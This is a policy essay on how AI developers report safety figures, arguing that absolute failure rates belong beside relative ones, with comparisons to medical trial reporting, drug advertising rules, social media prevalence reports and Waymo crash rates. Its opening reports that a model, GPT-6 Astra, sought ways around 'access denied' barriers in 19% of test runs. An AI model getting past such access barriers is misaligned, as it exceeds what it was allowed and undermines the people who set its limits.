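Even when a reduction is reported accurately, the remaining risk may be too high. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around barriers such as "access denied" messages in 19% of test runs, 70% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company deciding whether to give Astra access to its files would also need to know how often the model will meet such barriers in the company's work, and what happens when it gets past one. Conversely, some people may find a large relative increase tolerable if the rate stays low. OpenAI forecast 40% more disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses.

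AI policy researchers make a similar distinction between *marginal risk*, the difference from some baseline, and *absolute risk*, the total. In these terms, even an absolute reduction is a marginal figure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists possible baselines, including human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. It calls marginal risk a generally sensible measure, and easier to estimate than the total, but objects to using competitors as the baseline.

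As of October 2025, researchers had found at least six companies whose safety policies referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

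The argument for such a clause is reasonable. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, strict safeguards on an equally capable one may have large drawbacks and protect few people. But this depends on misusers knowing about the less protected model, being able to switch to it easily and gaining nothing from using both. The company must also judge the abilities and safeguards of its competitor's model correctly, often from incomplete public information.

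The argument is weakest for accidents, such as bad health advice, because they increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose two chatbots each handle 100,000 risky conversations a week, and one fails in 0.2% of them and the other in 1%. Together they fail 1,200 times a week. If the safer company relaxes its safeguards until its model also fails in 1%, it can truthfully say that its model is no riskier than the alternative, but the total rises to 2,000 failures a week.

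Other industries also use relative standards. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This works if the existing system is already acceptably safe. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

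*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only 2023-level technology, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success with 2023 technology, 4% with the best model now available and 4.4% with a new one. The new model adds 0.4 points to the post-AI baseline and 3.4 points to the pre-AI one. Both figures are absolute, so reporting the change in points instead of per cent doesn't solve the problem.

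The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Otherwise, each model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk keeps growing. If ten successive releases are each 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth is 2.6 times as risky as the model that preceded the first.

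## Writing a safety claim that readers can use

Medical editors and drug regulators agreed years ago that relative and absolute figures should be printed together. Their rules cover most of what a safety claim about an AI model should include, but experience in medicine shows that authors often ignore such rules.

### What medical rules require

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. The latest version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement* by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), covers outcomes that either happen or don't, such as death. For these, authors should give each group's result, the number of people analysed, a confidence interval and "both absolute and relative effect size". The companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, includes a model table row from a trial of early against delayed treatment for premature babies. The outcome was death, or still needing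 oxygen on the date the baby should have been born:

- early treatment: 429 of 1,344 babies, or 31.9%
- delayed treatment: 514 of 1,346 babies, or 38.2%
- ratio of the rates: 0.84, with an interval from 0.75 to 0.93
- difference: 6.3 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 9.9

A launch page could print the same four facts about two models in the same space.

An example in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of CONSORT, shows why the intervals matter. In a trial of two stomach drugs, 18.3% of patients on one drug died in hospital within 90 days, against 17.5% on the other. The reported difference was 0.93 percentage points, with an interval from just below zero to 1.88, so the drugs may not differ at all. A reader told only that one drug led to "5% more deaths" would miss that uncertainty.

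CONSORT has no legal force, though many journals and the main editors' associations endorse it. Compliance with this item is poor. In *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, Rombach, Knight and colleagues (2020) checked 198 trials published in January 2019. Only 16 (8%) gave both kinds of effect with intervals, and 75 (38%) gave no effect size, just a *p* value. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* reports compliance of 8–20% in other reviews. Endorsement may still help. A Cochrane review covering 16,604 trials found that journals endorsing CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 checklist items, although Hopewell and colleagues caution that this can't prove cause and effect.

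Rombach and colleagues suggest that the rule may be too demanding, since many researchers believe they must run two separate analyses to follow it. They argue that the rate in each group plus one measure of effect can fully describe the result. That is a sensible minimum for AI developers too, because anyone who has both rates can calculate the absolute difference.

A safety claim could follow the layout of the summary-of-findings tables in GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. Each outcome has one row, which shows the risk in the comparison group, the risk with the treatment, the relative effect, the number of participants and a rating of how certain the evidence is. Guideline writers use the tables by choice, and Cochrane expects them in its reviews.

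The closest medical equivalent of a launch page is a drug advertisement. The US drug regulator's guidance on numbers in consumer advertisements, FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023), recommends that companies print absolute figures "prominently and in direct conjunction with" any relative figure. In the FDA's example, an advertisement says that a drug cut the risk of stroke by 50%, then immediately adds that 1% of treated patients had a stroke, compared with 2% of the control group.

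Three of the FDA's smaller recommendations also suit AI claims. Companies should use the same denominator throughout, avoid rounding away rates below 1%, and not use a low probability to suggest that a serious risk is unimportant. A developer that calls its failures "extremely rare" without describing their severity would go against the last recommendation.

The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it, which forbids false or misleading drug promotion, is. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) describes a warning letter that the FDA sent to ImmunityBio over web pages for its cancer drug Anktiva. The trial had no comparison group, so the FDA held that readers couldn't tell whether the drug had caused the results. The pages disclosed this limitation in footnotes, but the FDA decided that the footnotes didn't make up for the misleading claims.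 A warning about "challenging prompts" that appears only in a system card is even further from the claim than a footnote would be.

Industry codes in other countries are more explicit. Under the code of the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board (PAAB), which reviews drug advertising in Canada, relative claims "must also include an indication of the absolute treatment effect", and companies may not emphasise the relative figure with larger type. In the UK, the drug industry's code authority, the PMCPA, says that relative risk "should never be referred to without also referring to the absolute risk". An earlier wording in the PMCPA's *Clause 7* also allows absolute risk to appear alone. The misuse of the COVID-19 vaccine figures suggests that this exception is too permissive.

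Less evidence exists on whether advertisers comply. *Adherence of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals to FDA Guidelines* examined 83 advertisements from November 2008 and found that 15 (18%) met every FDA guideline. Those advertisements were aimed at doctors and appeared 15 years before the current guidance, so the result only suggests that guidelines alone may not change much.

### What AI developers must disclose

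Three sets of rules could affect how a developer words a safety claim. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. US advertising law applies to every product, and under it the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it.

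| Rule | Both failure rates? | Comparator? | Rate in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No set format; detailed results go to the EU's AI Office | Only if the developer argues that a model is as safe as an earlier one | Developers must monitor models after release but need not publish a rate |
| California SB 53 | No; developers publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | No | No; developers report critical incidents to the state |
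| US advertising law | No, unless leaving them out misleads | No, but a comparison needs evidence | Only if the claim implies one |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to publish the two rates behind "82% less likely". The EU code tells developers to estimate how probable and how severe a harm is, but they can express the estimate in words, and the public sees at most a summary. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but most hateful or sexual responses fall far below its threshold for that risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

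Advertising law is the broadest of the three because it covers what a claim implies as well as what it states. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, Workado had built the tool on academic writing, and independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. A developer takes a similar risk when it presents a result from one kind of prompt as though the result applied to all use. If ordinary readers take "82% less likely" to mean 82% fewer failures in their own chats, the developer needs evidence about ordinary chats. OpenAI's qualifier, "on our internal evaluations", makes that reading less likely but doesn't rule it out.

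### Prevalence reports from social media

Social media companies already publish failure rates in real use. In late 2020, Facebook published its first estimate of how often users saw hate speech, which was 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views of content. Reviewers label a random sample of views, so widely seen posts count for more. YouTube followed in April 2021 with its "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. The rate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16–0.18%, which YouTube said was more than 70% lower than three years earlier.

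YouTube's statement includes a relative change, a new level and a denominator, so readers can calculate that the old level was at least 0.53–0.60%. For a chatbot, a response is the equivalent of a view, and failures per 100,000 responses are the equivalent of the violative view rate.

Critics of these reports point out that the companies write the rules, choose the samples and label the results, and that outsiders can't repeat the work. An average over all views also hides the users who see far more hate speech than others, and may hide weak moderation in less common languages. In 2022, Meta, Facebook's owner, published an audit by the accounting firm EY, which found that the company had calculated its figures according to its own stated criteria but did not assess whether those criteria were good.

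Developers are likely to object first that definitions change. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content in January 2025, so a later rate could fall even if users saw just as many insults. OpenAI also changes its graders. Developers can address this by measuring the old model again under the new definition, as OpenAI has done. When Williams and colleagues compared four ChatGPT models on challenging prompts, they recalculated GPT-5's failure rates because the graders had changed since its launch. Each time a definition changes, a developer could publish the old model's results under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from the definition. If the company no longer has the old responses, it should start a new series and say so.

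### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports crashes per million miles and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. In December 2023, after about 7.1 million miles without a human at the wheel, it published this result for crashes that injured anyone:

- human benchmark: 2.78 per million miles
- Waymo: 0.41 per million miles
- relative reduction: 85%
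- absolute reduction: 2.37 per million miles

Waymo's rate corresponds to about three crashes, which is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 56% to 97% if the human benchmark is exact. The estimate has since become more precise because the fleet passed 100 million miles in 2025.

Most criticism is about how Waymo's cars are compared with human drivers. People don't report every minor crash to the police, while Waymo must report even light contact to the US road safety regulator, so researchers have to adjust the human figures before comparing the two. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, and the company chooses where they drive. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. Waymo's own staff also wrote much of the research.

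A crash rate also omits dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after some of its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. An AI developer's table therefore needs a line stating what the developer did not measure.

Waymo's figures also help answer a second objection, that the worst events are too rare to measure. Human drivers in the US cause about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that drove 100 million miles without a fatal crash could still have a true rate of up to 3 per 100 million, more than twice the human figure. Waymo can therefore say much more about injuries than about deaths. It publishes rates for several levels of severity, and readers can see which ones are based on only a few crashes.

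An AI developer can likewise report a count of zero with its upper limit. Williams and colleagues did something close to this before they searched GPT-5.4's conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They calculated that, with about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to notice any new kind that occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000. This assumes that their search never misses a kind that appears ten times or more, and that there are at most ten new kinds. Readers can use the claim "We found no new kind of misbehaviour occurring more than about 3 times per 100,000 responses" because it includes the limit that "We found no new misbehaviour" leaves out.

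### A template

These models suggest one headline sentence and a small table. When the developer knows the rates in use, the headline would be:

*[New model] [failed in this way] R% less often than [old model] in ordinary use: X times per 100,000 responses, down from Y.*

The table has one row for the test and one for ordinary use:

| Where measured | Old model | New model | Relative change | Responses graded |
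|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | rate, with interval | rate, with interval | change, with interval | number per model |
| Ordinary use | Y per 100,000, with interval | X per 100,000, with interval | change, with interval | number per model |

Three notes go under it:

- what counts as a failure, how severe it is and who or what judged it
- how the developer chose the test prompts, and which conversations the rates in use cover
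- what the developer did not measure

The headline gives the relative change first because developers want to advertise it, and the FDA's stroke example uses the same order. The headline also reports how often the models failed and avoids "less likely". For test results, Yu and colleagues recommend terms such as "observed frequency" over "probability", because a probability suggests something about all future use.

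If the developer has no failure rates from ordinary use, the headline should name the test and give its two rates: "On prompts chosen to cause failures, the failure rate fell from Y% to X%. We have not measured the rate in ordinary use." Without the second sentence, some readers will assume that the rates apply to their own use.

The template departs from the FDA's advice in one respect, by using percentages for the test and failures per 100,000 for ordinary use. Figures in a single format would be easier to compare, but a test rate of 15.9% written as 15,900 per 100,000 looks like a count of real conversations. Different units may help readers distinguish test results from ordinary use. This is a guess, and the experiment proposed earlier could include a version to test it.

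Developers are most likely to skip the last note. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 specified the risks they left out and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Drug regulation has the same weakness. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review of how US patients and doctors learn about medicines, reports that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers considered important. The rest appeared only in review documents that can be hundreds of pages long, much as the limits of a safety test appear only in the system card.

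### GPT-4's 82% with the gaps marked

Applied to OpenAI's 2023 claim, the template gives a headline with more blanks than numbers:

*On [number] prompts chosen to be difficult, GPT-4 responded to [rate]% of requests for disallowed content, down from [rate]% for [version of GPT-3.5], a fall of 82%. In ordinary use, the rates were [rate] and [rate] per 100,000 responses.*

| Where measured | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Relative change | Responses graded |
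|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | [not published; probably at most 50%] | [not published; probably at most 9%] | −82% [no interval] | [not published] |
| Ordinary use | [not published] | [not published] | [not published] | [not published] |

- Failure: "incorrect behaviour" on disallowed prompts [whether this includes badly worded refusals: not published]
- Prompts: a "challenging set", in the words of OpenAI's caption [how the company chose them: not published]
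- Not measured: [not published]

The two upper limits are the earlier estimates from the axis of OpenAI's chart.

OpenAI could easily have filled most of the first row, because it needed both test rates to draw the chart. The second row would have been harder, because few people had used GPT-4 before its launch and there was little production traffic to measure. But ChatGPT had been running on GPT-3.5 since November 2022, and a sample of those conversations would have shown how often the old model failed. A reader who learned that it failed on, say, 20 of every 100,000 responses would have known that GPT-4 could prevent at most 20 failures per 100,000 responses.

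### The change in hateful responses with the gaps filled

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI has published nearly everything the template needs:

*GPT-5.2 Thinking gave hateful responses 53% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking in ordinary ChatGPT use: 18 times per 100,000 responses, down from 38.*

| Where measured | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Relative change | Responses graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
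| Challenging prompts | 15.9% | 2.1% | −87% [no interval] | [not given] |
| Ordinary use, per 100,000 | 38.0 (30 to 48) | 17.8 (13 to 25) | −53% (−30% to −69%) | about 200,000 per model |

- Failure: abusive, demeaning or violent content aimed at a protected group, as judged by GPT-5 Thinking [severity and the grader's error rate: not given]
- Conversations: November 12 to December 9, 2025 for GPT-5.1, and December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 for GPT-5.2
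- Not measured: business accounts, use through the API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files

The rates come from Williams and colleagues. The intervals are calculated from those rates, assuming one graded response per conversation, and account only for chance variation. The absolute reduction is about 20 per 100,000, with an interval from 10 to 31.

A headline based only on the test could have read "87% less likely". The percentage in the template's headline is smaller, but it describes what users encountered. A fourth note should give the rates for GPT-5 (11.4) and GPT-5.4 (39.0) so that readers don't mistake one good release for a trend.

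OpenAI couldn't have written this headline on launch day because the rate in use didn't exist yet, but it could have published a forecast. When Williams and colleagues later had both models answer conversations from GPT-5.1's period, the rate of hateful responses fell from 37.9 to 27.6 per 100,000, or by 27%. This underestimated the actual drop of 53%, but it was closer than the test's 87%. OpenAI could have written "we expect about 28 per 100,000, down from 38" on the launch page and replaced the forecast with the measured rate a month or two later.

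A developer might reasonably worry that journalists will quote such numbers out of context. Someone could multiply 17.8 per 100,000 by ChatGPT's 2 billion daily prompts and report 356,000 hateful responses a day. That headline would spread faster than the correction, even though it would be wrong, because the rate covers only one model and only some of its conversations.

Withholding the rates doesn't prevent this kind of error, though. News reports also dropped the conditions from OpenAI's relative figures, and one gave double the correct number of people confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. A developer can best guard against such errors by publishing the total itself, with the number of responses it covers and a breakdown by severity, since only the developer can show whether most of the failures are crude jokes that users asked for.

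### When competitors publish nothing

The hardest objection to publishing absolute figures is commercial. Suppose one company reports 18 hateful responses per 100,000 and its rival reports only that its model is "82% less likely" to produce them. The rival's model may be far worse, but critics can quote a failure rate only for the first company's. Even if both publish absolute rates, a company that defines hate strictly will count more failures in the same responses than one that defines it loosely.

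Drug companies in Canada and the UK face less of this problem because an industry code holds competitors to the same rule. AI developers could agree on a similar code through the Frontier Model Forum, their trade body for safety. It would only need to require members to publish the two underlying rates beside any relative safety figure, without setting a safe level or a common definition. The low compliance with CONSORT suggests that someone would also have to check that members follow the code, and a regulator or outside auditor would be more convincing than the members themselves.

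Outsiders could compare companies by running their models on the same public conversations with the same grader. Williams and colleagues suggest WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations, but caution that it may predict failures less well for other companies' models. Any ranking would be rough, but it would give companies less reason to withhold their own figures, because outsiders would publish figures for them anyway.

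A developer that has already disclosed its rates also risks little by being the first to put them on its launch page. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI printed both rates for its forecast of sexual content, which predicted an increase, so critics can already quote them. Moving such pairs of rates from the card to the launch page would reveal nothing new to competitors and would put them where most readers look. To be credible, the company would have to choose the categories before seeing the results and keep them from one release to the next, so that it can't drop a category when its rate gets worse.
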